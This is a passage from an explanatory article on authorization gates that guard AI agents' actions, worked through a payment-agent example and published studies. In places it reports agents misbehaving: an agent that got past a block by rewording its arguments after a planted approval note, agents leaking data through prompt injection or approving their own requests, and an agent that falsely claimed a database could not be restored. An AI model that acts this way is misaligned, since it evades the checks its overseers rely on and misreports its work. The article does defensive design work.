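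preconditions:  invoice unpaid, no fraud hold
```

The account line must contain the actual number. If it only pointed to the supplier record, someone could change the record after approval without changing the digest.

At 10:10, the approval is ten minutes old, so it has not expired. The amount and account are the same, so the digest matches, and the random number is unused. The payment passes everything in step 4. Only step 5, which finds that the invoice is already paid, prevents the supplier from receiving €400. The other safeguards catch different problems:

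| What goes wrong after the approval | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the amount or account | Digest |
| The agent waits until the next day | Expiry time |
| The agent uses the same approval twice | Single-use number |
| Another process pays the invoice | Recheck |

When the recheck fails, the software has to stop and prepare a new description, because the manager approved the payment under conditions that no longer hold. The lecture recommends that the software also return the reason for the failure and the state it observed, so that whoever takes over doesn't have to start from scratch.

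The digest detects changes only to what the description contains. In an exercise from the lecture, an agent has approval to publish grades for 120 students, but one score changes before it publishes them. If the approval covers only the assignment and the number of students, the changed score goes out unnoticed. Including a digest of the score file in the approval prevents this, because the change then voids the approval. Similarly, a manager's approval of a batch of 40 payments should apply only to those specific payments.

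For the final step, UT Austin recommends checking the outside world instead of relying on the agent's report. The Replit agent, for example, wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the database. For the invoice, the software would look up the payment at the bank and check that the accounts system now shows the invoice as paid. This can't prevent a duplicate payment, but it may let the company notice one the same day and ask for the money back.

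### Permission to act, and permission to act now

The lecture's approval can end through use, expiry or a change in the conditions. That doesn't cover a manager who changes their mind at 10:07, or a company that lowers its payment limit at 10:05. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work for the security company Chengdu Havenlon, address both cases in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. They propose a common set of rules that products from different vendors could follow.

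One design separates three things that an ordinary approval combines. The decision record documents that one exact action met the policy, given certain evidence. The execution grant is the authority to carry out that action. Redemption is the use of the grant, and the gate checks at that moment whether the authority is still valid.

A grant starts as "issued" and can become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". It can never return to "issued". Redemption succeeds only if:

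- the grant is still in the "issued" state and within its time limit;
- the action is exactly the one in the decision record;
- the policies have the same versions as when the gate made the decision;
- the evidence and the recorded context are unchanged;
- the policies still permit the action, and every required piece of evidence is still valid.

Evidence can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence. Only valid evidence counts towards permission, but distinguishing the other four helps whoever has to fix the problem. If the evidence has expired, the gate may only need a fresh reading, while a conflict means someone has to find out which source is wrong.

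If the policy changes before a permission is redeemed, the permission becomes unusable. The gate then has to decide again under the new policy, which may well allow the payment.

Wu and colleagues built a small demonstration for digital currency transfers. In it, the gate permits a transfer of 7,500 units to a named recipient. The grant no longer works if the recipient changes or the approval expires. The program returned the expected result in all 34 tests of decisions and all 15 tests of what happens to records and grants afterwards. In each of 100 trials, the researchers sent 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they ran a revocation and a redemption concurrently, and no transfer went through after a revocation.

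These tests show that a program can follow the rules, but the conditions were easy. The grants were in one computer's memory, and a single lock covered both the grant and the simulated transfer. A real payment involves a bank that the company's lock doesn't cover.

Requiring an unchanged context could also be too strict for a busy account. In the example, the context includes the account's exact balance. If the balance is 10,000 units and somebody else withdraws 10, the grant for 7,500 becomes unusable, although the account still holds enough money. Muro's test of relevance would let the transfer proceed. A company could avoid many of these refusals by recording the condition the decision needs, such as a balance of at least 7,500, instead of the balance itself.

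### The 18 written traces

Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract also ties each approval to versions of the context, the rules, the software component, its input and its output. If any of them changes before the action runs, the approval is void.

Zabolotnii tested this with 18 short histories, or traces, written by hand. Each trace contains updates to the state, a verification step and a final proposed action, and some also include a request for review and an approval. The study compared the full contract with three simpler versions:

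| Version | Expected results matched (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Full contract | 18 |
| Current checks only, with no memory of earlier steps | 12 |
| Accepts verifications and approvals from before a change | 13 |
| Assumes that a reviewer is always available | 16 |

These are conformance checks, which test whether a program follows its own specification. Zabolotnii wrote the policy, the traces and the expected results, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The simpler versions fail by design, because each lacks something that certain traces require. The counts show which errors each omission causes, but not how often those errors would occur in a real company.

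To prevent unnecessary refusals, the contract requires a reviewer to be available only when the gate requests a decision. If a reviewer approves a payment and then goes off duty, the approval remains valid.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

The state of the world also includes what the agent has already done. An agent may have permission to read a file and to publish a web page, but not to publish that file's contents. A gate that checks each call separately could allow both steps and so let the agent publish the contents.

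*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. Maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public address directory. The value is really a server password. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but together they publish the password.

AGATE, which the researchers built at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, keeps three kinds of history:

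- **Sources.** When the agent reads a file or web page, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character fragments and records where they came from. If a later call would send data across a protected boundary, it looks for the same fragments in the outgoing data.
- **Grants.** An approval applies to one session and one exact set of arguments. By default, it lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses.
- **Effects.** AGATE groups requests by their target. If the agent contacts the same outside address again, the request needs another approval, even if its content is different.

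AGATE separates permission to use a tool from permission to send particular data. In the DNS example, the agent may be allowed to update records, but AGATE can still refuse the call because it contains text from a protected file. A statement in a document that someone has approved an action also can't create a grant.

The researchers collected 153 records of attacks, including some that the agents refused. In one set of tests without AGATE, the scenarios openly described the attack, and the agents carried it out in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24. In another set, the attack consisted of routine-looking steps, and the agents carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in 9. The comparison is rough because the two sets used different scenarios, but it fits the idea that models are less likely to refuse a harmful plan when each step looks ordinary.

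They then ran 63 scenarios twice on each of two agent platforms, for 252 runs. AGATE could block calls on DeepSeek Harness but could only record them on OpenCode. Twelve scenarios targeted a particular business tool, such as one for issuing refunds. The agents made the targeted call in all twelve on OpenCode but in only two on DeepSeek Harness.

The comparison is seriously flawed as evidence for blocking because an instruction that carried the scenario's content reached the agents on OpenCode but not those on DeepSeek Harness. The difference may therefore come from the missing instruction or from the platforms themselves. Also, one of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a legitimate message.

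The other call showed how an agent can get around AGATE. An agent tried to permanently delete emails because a planted note claimed the user had approved it. AGATE refused the call after a data check. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and a later call to the simulated deletion tool went through. Checks that match copied text generally have this weakness, since an agent can paraphrase or translate a secret. The design includes a way to decode some common disguises, but the tests did not cover it.

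AGATE also blocked legitimate work, refusing eight calls across 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five were refused because the agent was reusing text for a legitimate purpose, and two because AGATE confused files with similar names. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

Because PCAS spreads its "tainted" label, an unrelated email in the same conversation can make a payment suspect. AGATE avoids this error, but it can fail to track a secret once the agent rewords it.

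For all 63 scenarios on both platforms, the researchers replayed the stored events and got the same history that AGATE had built during the runs. This shows that the records are consistent, but it can't reveal events that AGATE never recorded. In an earlier deployment, one effect appeared about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and the record contained no event for it. Software that checks for effects immediately after a call could also miss a late one.

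### Facts the gate cannot check

Some relevant facts are not available through any interface. A finance employee may decide over the phone to stop paying a supplier and enter the hold an hour later. Until then, the gate will not find the hold, however often it checks the list. The company could change its working practices to require staff to enter a hold before they do anything else.

A trusted source can also be wrong. If a clerk matches the 10:05 payment to the wrong invoice, the accounts system will keep showing invoice 2291 as unpaid, and the recheck will pass. Wu and colleagues state that "valid" means only that the evidence meets the policy's requirements, and that it may still be false. Comparing the accounts system with the bank's list of payments would expose this error, but would not help if both sources took their data from the same faulty import.

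### The interval after the last check

Even when every source is correct, some time passes between the recheck and the payment. If the recheck happens at 10:10:00 and the bank pays a tenth of a second later, another process could pay the invoice in between. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026), whose sole author works at the company TraslaIA, proves that no amount of rechecking can completely close this gap.

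The proof describes one possible sequence of events. Let *s* be the state when the gate checks action *a*, and let *s*\* be the state when the action runs:

1. In state *s*, the action is permissible, and the gate records "allow".
2. Something outside the gate's control changes the state to *s*\*, in which *a* is not permissible.
3. The software carries out *a* because the gate has already recorded "allow".

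The only general solution is to make the check and the action atomic, so that the state can't change between them. Adding another check before step 3 only creates a new interval after that check. A better policy doesn't help either, because the policy returned the correct decision for the state it received.

The theorem assumes that outside changes can happen at any moment and that the gate cannot prevent them. The gap disappears if only one process can act, or if a lock stops all relevant changes from the check until the action finishes. Fernandez counts such a lock as one way of making the step atomic. The result is therefore close to a restatement of its assumptions, but it does show that a faster or more detailed check is not enough.

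The state can also change while a payment awaits a manager's approval. The gate has to check the state again once the approval arrives, and this check and the payment also have to be a single atomic operation.

By this standard, most established authorization tools leave a gap between decision and action, because they return a decision and let another program act on it. Fernandez puts the policy engines Open Policy Agent and Cedar in this group, along with Amazon's system for controlling access to its cloud. He classifies his own Agent Control Protocol as atomic because it issues and uses up a permission in one step with its ledger. That protects facts in the ledger, but records in a bank or accounts system outside it can still change.

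The system that holds the fact can often close the gap between the check and the action. For the invoice, the agent could ask the accounts system to change the status from "unpaid" to "payment in progress" only if it is still "unpaid". A database can check and change the status in a single step. If the other process has to make the same change before it pays, only one of them can succeed, and the other has to stop. The agent reserves the invoice much as it would reserve money from a budget.

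The fraud hold is harder because it is in a different system from the payment. Locking the hold list, the accounts system and the bank together would make the check and the payment atomic, but few banks would let a customer lock their systems. The company will usually have to accept a short interval between the check and the payment. If holds arrive at random, cutting that interval from ten minutes to a tenth of a second makes a hold about 6,000 times less likely to fall inside it. An attacker who can choose when to act may still hit the interval.

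## Why an unknown answer should not count as permission

If the list of fraud holds is unreachable, the gate cannot tell whether it may pay the €200 invoice. Escalating the payment is cautious, but it also lets a broken server hold up an invoice that is almost certainly fine. The argument for escalating has four premises:

1. A missing answer is not evidence that the action is safe.
2. Wrongly allowing an action can cost far more than wrongly pausing it.
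3. An attacker or a fault can cause the missing answer.
4. A person may be able to find out what the gate could not.

Each premise is true of some actions and doubtful for others.

### What a missing answer means

When the gate's query to the hold list times out, a hold is as likely as it was before the query, unless the outage and the hold are connected.

One objection to stopping payments during an outage is that few of them would go to suppliers with a hold. If 2 in every 1,000 payments do, 99.8% of the payments let through would be fine. The company evidently didn't want to rely on those odds on ordinary days, or it wouldn't have built the check. But an automatic check costs almost nothing compared with a person's time, so it can make sense to run the check whenever it works and still not ask anyone when it doesn't.

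Programs often treat a missing answer as a favorable one, even though nobody decided that they should. Bhardwaj and colleagues found many examples in the checkers for their own 69 ready-made agent tasks. They call a check vacuous if it passes whenever the thing it examines is absent. In one task, the agent had to repair accounts that didn't balance. The checker required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed by deleting all the transactions.

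Another checker searched for invented legal citations. Its search pattern came from a list of known law reports, so it missed citations to any report not on the list. When the researchers tested it with a made-up case cited to an unlisted report, it found no citations, and therefore no false ones, so it passed the document.

The remedy is to confirm that there is something to check. The accounts checker now has a list of the original transactions and fails if any are missing. A hold check could similarly confirm that its list has loaded and contains a plausible number of entries before it reports "no hold".

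The researchers also found checks that let the thing being checked supply the answer. One rule required every passing verdict to come with a reason, but it used the text's own method to check whether the text had content. A specially built piece of text could therefore be empty and still pass. A payment gate would make the same mistake if it filled a gap in the hold list with the agent's statement that there was no hold.

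### The break-even probability

Whether an unknown is worth a person's time depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action runs, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the share of errors that the review catches. Allowing the action costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus (1 − *r*)*pL* for the errors that the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper if

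*c* + (1 − *r*)*pL* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *c* / (*rL*).

If a review costs €5, the break-even probabilities are:

| Loss if the action is wrong | Review catches every error | Review catches half |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 2.5% | 5% |
| €100,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

A review costs €5. If the probability of a hold is 0.2%, a review prevents an average loss of up to €200 on a €100,000 payment and up to 40 cents on the €200 invoice. Even a perfect review would be worth its cost only for payments above €2,500, and the payment agent can't pay more than €500 at a time. On these figures, the company would do better to let the agent's payments through than to review each one.

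The large difference between the two kinds of error justifies escalating unknowns with a large possible loss. It justifies escalating small payments only if the probability of a loss is higher than it appears, so it isn't enough by itself to justify escalating every unknown.

### What a pause can cost

The €5 also leaves out the cost of delay. If every pause costs a further *d*, the break-even probability rises to (*c* + *d*) / (*rL*). For example, if pausing the €200 invoice loses a €15 early-payment discount, the break-even probability rises from 2.5% to 10%.

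A pause can do much more harm than that if it comes halfway through a task. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent trying to rent a flat for its user. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit.

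In this example the check failed rather than returning an unknown answer, but the deposit would also be lost if the monitor had stopped the task because a server was down. A person could have negotiated with the agency or decided to send the documents anyway. Bhatia and Neuman propose that the permission include a way to recover, so that whatever stops the task can also limit the damage. They worry that easy and reliable recovery might tempt developers to weaken the original checks. Their position paper relies on a hypothetical case, so it can't show how often pauses cause losses this large.

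A simpler precaution is to run as many checks as possible before the first irreversible step. Before paying the deposit, the agent could have asked which documents the agency required.

There is little evidence about how much disruption pausing causes in practice. Zabolotnii found few false refusals in his tests, but he points out that this doesn't show failing closed causes little disruption, because he did not measure delays, queues or denied service in a real deployment.

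### When the outage is no accident

The 0.2% figure comes from days when the hold list was working. To decide what to do during an outage, the company needs the probability of a hold when the list is unreachable, which can be very different.

Suppose the list is unreachable for 1% of payments to ordinary suppliers. Some of the suppliers with holds are fraudsters who have learned to overload the server, so it is unreachable for half of the payments to suppliers with holds. Then

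P(hold | outage) = (0.002 × 0.5) / (0.002 × 0.5 + 0.998 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

That is far above the 2.5% threshold, so the €200 invoice is now worth reviewing. If the list failed for only 0.1% of ordinary payments, the probability would be about 50%. An outage is therefore more suspicious when the source is normally more reliable.

The company doesn't know how often fraudsters can cause an outage. Its records are little help, because a check that returned unknown left no result to count. Once the list was working again, the company could look up the holds and work out how many of the unknowns should have been refused. A low number would be reassuring about accidental outages, but it wouldn't help much to predict what an attacker might do after discovering that outages let payments through.

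Bhatia and Neuman distinguish between whether an action follows the rules and whether it is what the user wanted. A company can confirm afterwards that a payment was within budget, but it can't observe what the user had in mind, and users' feedback partly measures what they will tolerate. The researchers therefore doubt that anyone can properly calibrate a confidence threshold for judging intent. They suggest basing the required confidence mainly on whether the action is reversible, which is easier to establish.

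Failing closed also gives attackers something to exploit. Someone who can take down the hold list can stop every payment. If unknown answers go to human reviewers, an attacker can trigger many of them, and Saha warns that an agent could overwhelm a human approver with proposals. For most companies, an afternoon without payments is better than paying a fraudster, but that may not be true where the attacker wants to stop the system, as might happen at a hospital or a power station.

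### What a person can add

Escalation helps if the reviewer has another way to find the answer. Someone in finance may remember the hold or be able to phone the colleague who enters holds. If the reviewer can only check the same unreachable list, *r* is close to zero, and the escalation costs €5 only to replace the gate's guess with the reviewer's.

Reviewers miss things even when the information is available. If finance staff caught only 13.6% of bad payments, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands, reviewing the €200 invoice would be worthwhile only if the probability that it was bad exceeded about 18%. A finance clerk who gets one question a week would probably catch more.

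### Five ways to respond

Allowing and escalating are not the only options:

| Response | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The possible loss is small and nobody gains by causing an outage | Attackers learn to cause outages |
| Deny | The action is optional, or the agent has a safe alternative | Legitimate work fails and nobody finds out why |
| Retry the check | The fault is likely to last only seconds | Repeated requests overload a struggling server |
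| Hold | Waiting costs little and the source should recover | A deadline passes |
| Escalate | The possible loss is large and a person has another source | People spend their time on harmless cases |

Retrying here means repeating the check, not the payment.

If the company can't wait, the choice is between allowing, denying and escalating. Suppose that refusing a good payment costs €40 in late fees and staff time, and that a €5 review catches every error. For the €200 invoice, the average costs are:

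- Allow: 200*p*
- Deny: 40(1 − *p*)
- Escalate: 5

Allowing the action has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 2.5%, denying it does when *p* is above 87.5%, and escalating it for review does in between. The range for escalating is wide because the loss from a review is small compared with the loss from either mistake. It narrows if reviews are burdensome or unreliable.

Most invoices can wait. For the payment agent, I would have the gate retry the hold check for a few seconds, then keep the payment pending until the list is back. It would escalate to a person only if the outage continued as the due date approached. This has almost no downside, so it makes sense even if the chance of a hold really is 0.2%. It also removes most of the benefit an attacker would get from an outage.

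When the gate escalates, the reviewer's approval should not simply override the missing answer. Zabolotnii's contract requires a qualified reviewer to resolve the problem or take responsibility for it under a recorded policy, and the gate then evaluates the action again. The reviewer's finding therefore has to count as evidence for the hold check, or the check would still return unknown and the gate would escalate the same payment again.

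### What five designs do

The designs differ in what they do when the gate cannot decide and in when they involve a person:

| Design | If the gate cannot decide | When it asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport | Denies | The passport requires approval (not yet implemented in the reference version) |
| Fatmi's Faramesh | Denies after a crash, a timeout or a missing policy; defers or denies if the network connection fails | The verdict is "defer" |
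| Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract | Blocks the action, then retries, switches component, escalates, defers or stops | The policy selects escalation |
| AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues | Depends on how the company has connected it to the agent platform | No permission covers the request, or the request repeats an earlier one |
| Saha's Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP) | Fails closed, fails open or allows a short cached list, as the company has chosen | The policy requires approval, or the action cannot be undone |

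Only Zabolotnii's contract gives each check an explicit "unknown" result and a choice of responses to it. The other designs mostly involve people because a policy requires their consent, not because a fact is missing. AADP, for instance, defines twelve reasons for a verdict, but none means that the decision point could not establish a fact. A company that wanted to escalate when the hold list was unavailable would have to add its own reason.

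Denial is therefore the more common response. Fatmi treats missing information as grounds for denial, so Faramesh would presumably refuse the €200 invoice during the outage. In his tests on a single computer, all 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop ended in denial or deferral. Denial is simple and works even when nobody is available to answer.

When AGATE finds no permission for a request and a user is present, it asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, AGATE denies the request and the agent stops. AGATE keeps the request so that an operator can later approve that exact one.

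AGATE responds differently to failures in its own software depending on the installation. On DeepSeek Harness, in the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, it denies the call. Another version lets only the tools that the operator has explicitly allowed run. Where AGATE only records events, a failure doesn't stop any calls. A company therefore has to test its own installation to find out how it fails.

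### Bad requests and broken gates

A plain denial can hide its cause. If the gate reports only that it denied a payment, the agent may tell the supplier that company policy forbids the payment, when the actual problem is a crashed server that nobody has noticed.

Saha therefore treats bad requests differently from failures of the gate itself. If a request has a missing field or a value of the wrong type, the decision point must deny it and give "malformed" as the reason. It must not crash or return a network error, because each enforcement point would then have to interpret the failure, and one of them might let the action run.

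If the policy store is broken or the budget ledger is unavailable, the enforcement point treats the decision point as unreachable, not as having returned a denial. The web version of the protocol also separates denials from failures in its status codes. A denial returns 200, the code for success, because the evaluation worked. Codes in the 400s and 500s mean the protocol or the infrastructure failed.

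The payment stops either way. The agent can correct a malformed request and send it again, but an engineer has to fix a broken ledger.

Bhardwaj and colleagues reached a similar rule for checking finished work. Their checkers can pass the work, reject it or report that they were unable to judge it. Suppose a checker can't read a data file. If the agent was supposed to write the file, the checker should reject the work and let the agent try again. If the file is part of the checker's own reference data, the agent can't repair it, so the run should stop. The file's contents may be identical in both cases, so the checker has to decide based on who was responsible for the file. Each task already has a list of files the agent may not change, which establishes that responsibility in advance.

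They wrote this rule after finding that 24 of their own checkers broke it. They tested the checkers on 233 altered copies, known as mutants, of work that had already passed. A program without access to the checkers made the alterations, which left 171 mutants damaged and 62 still correct. The mutants were data files, documents and programs, not actions proposed by an agent.

For 84 of the 233 mutants, or 36%, the checker reported that it could not run. In every case, the cause was an empty or malformed file from the agent, which the checker should have rejected. In normal use, this error would have ended the agent's run instead of telling the agent to fix the file.

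The mistake also distorted the error rate. The researchers left out mutants that a checker had not judged, including every mutant for seven tasks. The checkers appeared to accept no damaged work because the difficult cases were not counted. After the repairs, the checkers judged all 233 mutants and accepted none of the damaged ones. But when the researchers tried a new set of alterations, the same checkers accepted 23.3% of the damaged work. The earlier zero was mostly a result of repairing the checkers using those particular tests.

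A study of one group's checkers for finished work found 47 faults in checkers that had passed review. In 34 cases, the checker accepted damaged work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial repair. In another 11, it reported a rejection as an inability to judge, and in two it rejected correct work. Because these checkers came from one group and judged finished work, the counts don't estimate how often authorization gates make such mistakes.

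The 84 errors were also in the safer direction, since a failure and an unknown both block the action. A payment gate that made this mistake would waste people's time, and an agent might exploit it. If malformed requests counted as unknown, the agent could leave out a field so that its request went to a person instead of being refused.

### When the action should run anyway

Saha requires the company to choose in advance what an enforcement point does when it cannot reach the decision point. He recommends failing closed, and the software must never fail open by default. An intermediate setting, "fail static", allows only actions on a locally stored list. These actions must be read-only or reversible and must not need a budget, an approval or any special condition.

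Failing static is the best answer to the complaint that a gate can halt all work. During an outage, the payment agent could still read invoices and prepare payments, but not send them. But the stored list can become outdated. If someone used the emergency stop during the outage, the stop presumably wouldn't reach the enforcement point, and the agent would keep reading invoices.

Reading is a reasonable exception if the agent is already allowed to see the data, the request changes nothing, and the agent can't send what it reads to anyone else while the gate is down. Without the last condition, the agent could leak data it was allowed to read.

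Reversible actions can also be an exception. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a gate for agents that load packaged instructions, called skills. If nobody has verified a skill, every irreversible call the agent makes while using it goes to a person, but reversible calls can run. A company has to be strict about what counts as reversible. Saha points out that a second message can't unsend the first, and that a refund request may arrive after the recipient has moved the money. He advises against calling an action reversible if undoing it depends on someone outside the company's control.

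Emergency access is a harder case. Faramesh treats an emergency override as another input and then evaluates the action as usual. This keeps the override within the rules and on record, and it helps when the normal policy is too strict. It doesn't help when the gate itself has crashed, so a company also needs a separate route, such as credentials in a safe. This exception is justified if only named people can use the credentials, the access expires quickly, and someone reviews every use afterwards. The agent should not be able to declare the emergency itself.

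In medicine, waiting can do more harm than a wrong action, and Zabolotnii acknowledges that a fail-closed policy can delay care. Suppose an agent is preparing a medication order and cannot reach the patient's list of current medicines. A routine prescription can wait, but treatment for a severe allergic reaction can't. The gate can still block the agent's order as long as a clinician can give the drug without the agent. If the hospital has made the agent the only route to treatment, blocking it becomes dangerous, so the hospital needs to set up another route and practise using it before the gate fails.

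Stopping can be dangerous for some machines. A robot arm that freezes while pressing on someone's hand may cause a worse injury than one that lets go. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) presents a gate for robots controlled by language models that fails closed for ordinary tasks but can authorize a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for help. A separate policy allows each of these actions only under narrow conditions, because letting go, for example, is the wrong response if the arm is holding a heavy object above someone. *AuthGuard-R* also warns that a gate crash must not cause the robot to carry out the model's last proposed action.

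## Handing the decision to a person

At 10:00, the payment agent proposes to pay the €200 invoice, which is due today. The list of fraud holds has been unreachable since 09:52, several retries have failed, and the other four checks pass. The gate escalates the payment to a person, who has to find out whether a fraud hold applies.

### From suspension to outcome

The gate suspends the payment by saving the exact tool call and telling the agent that its request is pending. Meanwhile, the agent can work on other invoices. The company has to decide whether to keep the €200 reserved while the payment is suspended. Reserving it prevents other agents from spending that money for as long as the reviewer takes to answer, but without a reservation the budget may have run out by then.

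The gate then writes a request for the reviewer, which could look like this:

```
action:        pay invoice 2291, 200.00 EUR
to:            supplier S-118, account number in full
passed:        approved list, 500 EUR limit, daily budget, invoice unpaid
unknown:       fraud hold (list unreachable since 09:52)
last reading:  no hold on S-118 at 09:51
question:      is there a fraud hold on S-118 now?
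if no answer:  request expires at 16:00, invoice stays unpaid
```

All of this should come from the gate's own records, because an agent that has obeyed a fraudster's email may make the payment sound safe. The request should also contain a question that a person can answer. A bare "Allow this action?" gives the reviewer too little information to decide, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Actions shows prompts of that kind, as does the agent Manus by default.

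Sometimes the reviewer also needs to know what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent told to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The reviewer can spot the problem only if the request includes the user's original restriction and the source of the file's contents.

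The request should go to someone who has authority over the question and a way to answer it. For a fraud hold, that is a member of the finance team, preferably not the person who asked for the payment. If the reviewer doesn't respond, the gate can pass the request to a deputy with the same authority.

The gate records the outcome as an approval, a rejection or an expiry, along with the reviewer's name, the time and the reason. An expiry means nobody looked at the payment, so the agent shouldn't report it to the supplier as a refusal. A rejection needs to state whether it covers one action or a whole approach, a distinction that Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend letting users make in *Let the Agent Do It?*. If finance rejects the payment because it suspects fraud, the agent shouldn't try again through a different payment tool.

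### Silence and self-approval

If nobody has approved the payment by 16:00, it must not run. Some office workflows approve a request automatically when nobody objects in time. That is convenient for holiday forms but dangerous for payments, because a fraudster would only have to get the agent to propose one on a Friday night, when nobody is likely to be there to object. In Faramesh, a deferral can end with approval, rejection, a timeout or new information, but the action runs only if the gate returns an explicit permit.

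The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. This is easy to get wrong when the agent has broad access to office software. If the company accepts approvals by email and the agent can send email from the manager's account, it can approve anything it proposes. A coding agent that can edit its own permission file can do the same. The approval must therefore come through a channel that the agent cannot use, such as a prompt on the manager's phone.

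The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written jointly with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, tells organizations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. It also suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. A second agent can be a useful check, but it may make the same mistake as the first if both read the same fraudulent email.

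An agent's claim that somebody has already consented is not an approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports attack tests in which an agent claimed that a user had asked it to save something to its memory. The attack succeeded under every approval design because the policy permitted such requests without asking anyone.

### Approval as a change to the record

It would be simple to let the reviewer's approval release the payment directly. Faramesh works differently. Its gate computes a verdict from three inputs, the action *A*, the policy *P* and the recorded state *S*:

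Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*) ∈ {permit, defer, deny}

An approval changes *S* to a new state *S′*, and the gate then computes Eval(*A*, *P*, *S′*). The payment runs only if the result is "permit".

Suppose the gate has not reserved the €200, and a finance employee confirms at 10:20 that there is no hold on the supplier. By then, another agent has made a €200 payment, raising the day's spending from €700 to €900. When the gate checks the new state, which contains both facts, the hold check passes but the budget check fails, because the payment would bring the total to €1,100. If the approval had released the payment directly, the company would have overspent by €100, even though the employee had answered correctly.

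The gate has saved the action, so the second evaluation doesn't involve the language model. If the model ran again, it might produce a slightly different action from the one the employee had reviewed.

In Fatmi's design, identical requests waiting for a decision all receive the same one. In a test on one computer, 500 identical requests waited for one approval, and half received it within 2.1 milliseconds after it arrived. Requests must count as identical only if they match in every detail that distinguishes one payment from another. If the saved action left out the invoice number, the gate would treat two genuine €200 invoices from the same supplier as one and pay only the first.

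Fatmi leaves the interface and the choice of reviewer to the company. He also requires every deferred action to end in "permit" or "deny". This is awkward if a different source has failed by the time the approval arrives. The gate could then deny the old request and open a new one about the new unknown.

### What a reviewer may override

Evaluating the action again prevents an approval from overriding every check at once. The policy still has to specify which checks a person can affect, and who that person is. For the payment agent, a sensible division would be:

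| Problem | Example | What can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | The hold list is unreachable | Finance establishes whether there is a hold |
| The policy requires consent | First payment to a new supplier | The manager named in the policy approves it |
| The action exceeds a limit | A €20,000 payment | Whoever sets the limit changes the policy |
| A check has found a danger | The supplier has a fraud hold | The team that placed the hold lifts it |
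| The approval doesn't match the action | The account number has changed | Nothing: the agent has to make a new request |

The reviewer of one payment should not be able to waive the €500 limit, because that would turn it into a suggestion. However, companies do have legitimate exceptions, and they can write the ones they expect into the policy:

amount ≤ €500, or (amount ≤ €5,000 and the finance manager has approved)

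A €2,000 payment then needs the manager's approval, while a €20,000 payment fails no matter who approves it. The company has set the limit on the manager's authority in advance, without pressure from a supplier demanding money. If a genuine €20,000 bill arrives, somebody has to change the policy or pay it without the agent. That may take a day, but large exceptions should be rare enough to make the delay tolerable.

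A reviewer may also want to change the request, for instance by paying €150 of a disputed €200. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), a paper from the vendor Kamiwaza, lists six responses besides allowing and denying: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. A modified payment is a new action, so the gate has to evaluate it from the start. Otherwise, a reviewer could accidentally break a limit that the original payment met.

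### One reviewer for fifty agents

Suppose a company has 50 agents, each making 20 tool calls an hour, and the gate escalates 2% of the calls. That is 1,000 calls and 20 escalations an hour. At three minutes each, the reviews take 60 minutes, which seems just manageable for one person.

One person cannot keep up, because requests arrive at random. In quiet periods, the reviewer runs out of work and can't start on requests that haven't arrived yet. In busy periods, requests pile up, and the reviewer has no spare time to catch up afterwards. The queue therefore tends to get longer and has no stable average length.

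A standard queueing model shows how waiting times increase as the reviewer gets busier. Let *ρ* be the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. If requests arrive independently and review times vary randomly around an average of three minutes, the average wait before a review begins is

3 × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) minutes.

| Share of calls escalated | Reviews per hour | Reviewer's time used | Average wait |
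|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 1.5% | 15 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 1.8% | 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 1.9% | 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 2% | 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Cutting the escalation rate from 2% to 1% makes an impossible workload easy for one reviewer. Adding a second reviewer helps just as much. At 20 requests an hour, two people sharing one queue would keep the average wait to about a minute without working any faster, and each would be busy half the time.

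The model gives another reason not to treat silence as consent. If the gate approved requests automatically after 30 minutes, it would approve many that a reviewer who was busy 95% of the time had not read. These unread approvals would be most common when reviewers were busiest.

Outages are a bigger problem than ordinary traffic. If the budget ledger goes down for five minutes and every call needs it, the gate escalates about 83 calls instead of one or two. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes more than four hours. A reviewer who normally spends half of each hour on reviews has only the other half to clear the backlog, so it takes more than eight hours, and a reviewer with no spare time never clears it.

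### Keeping requests out of the queue

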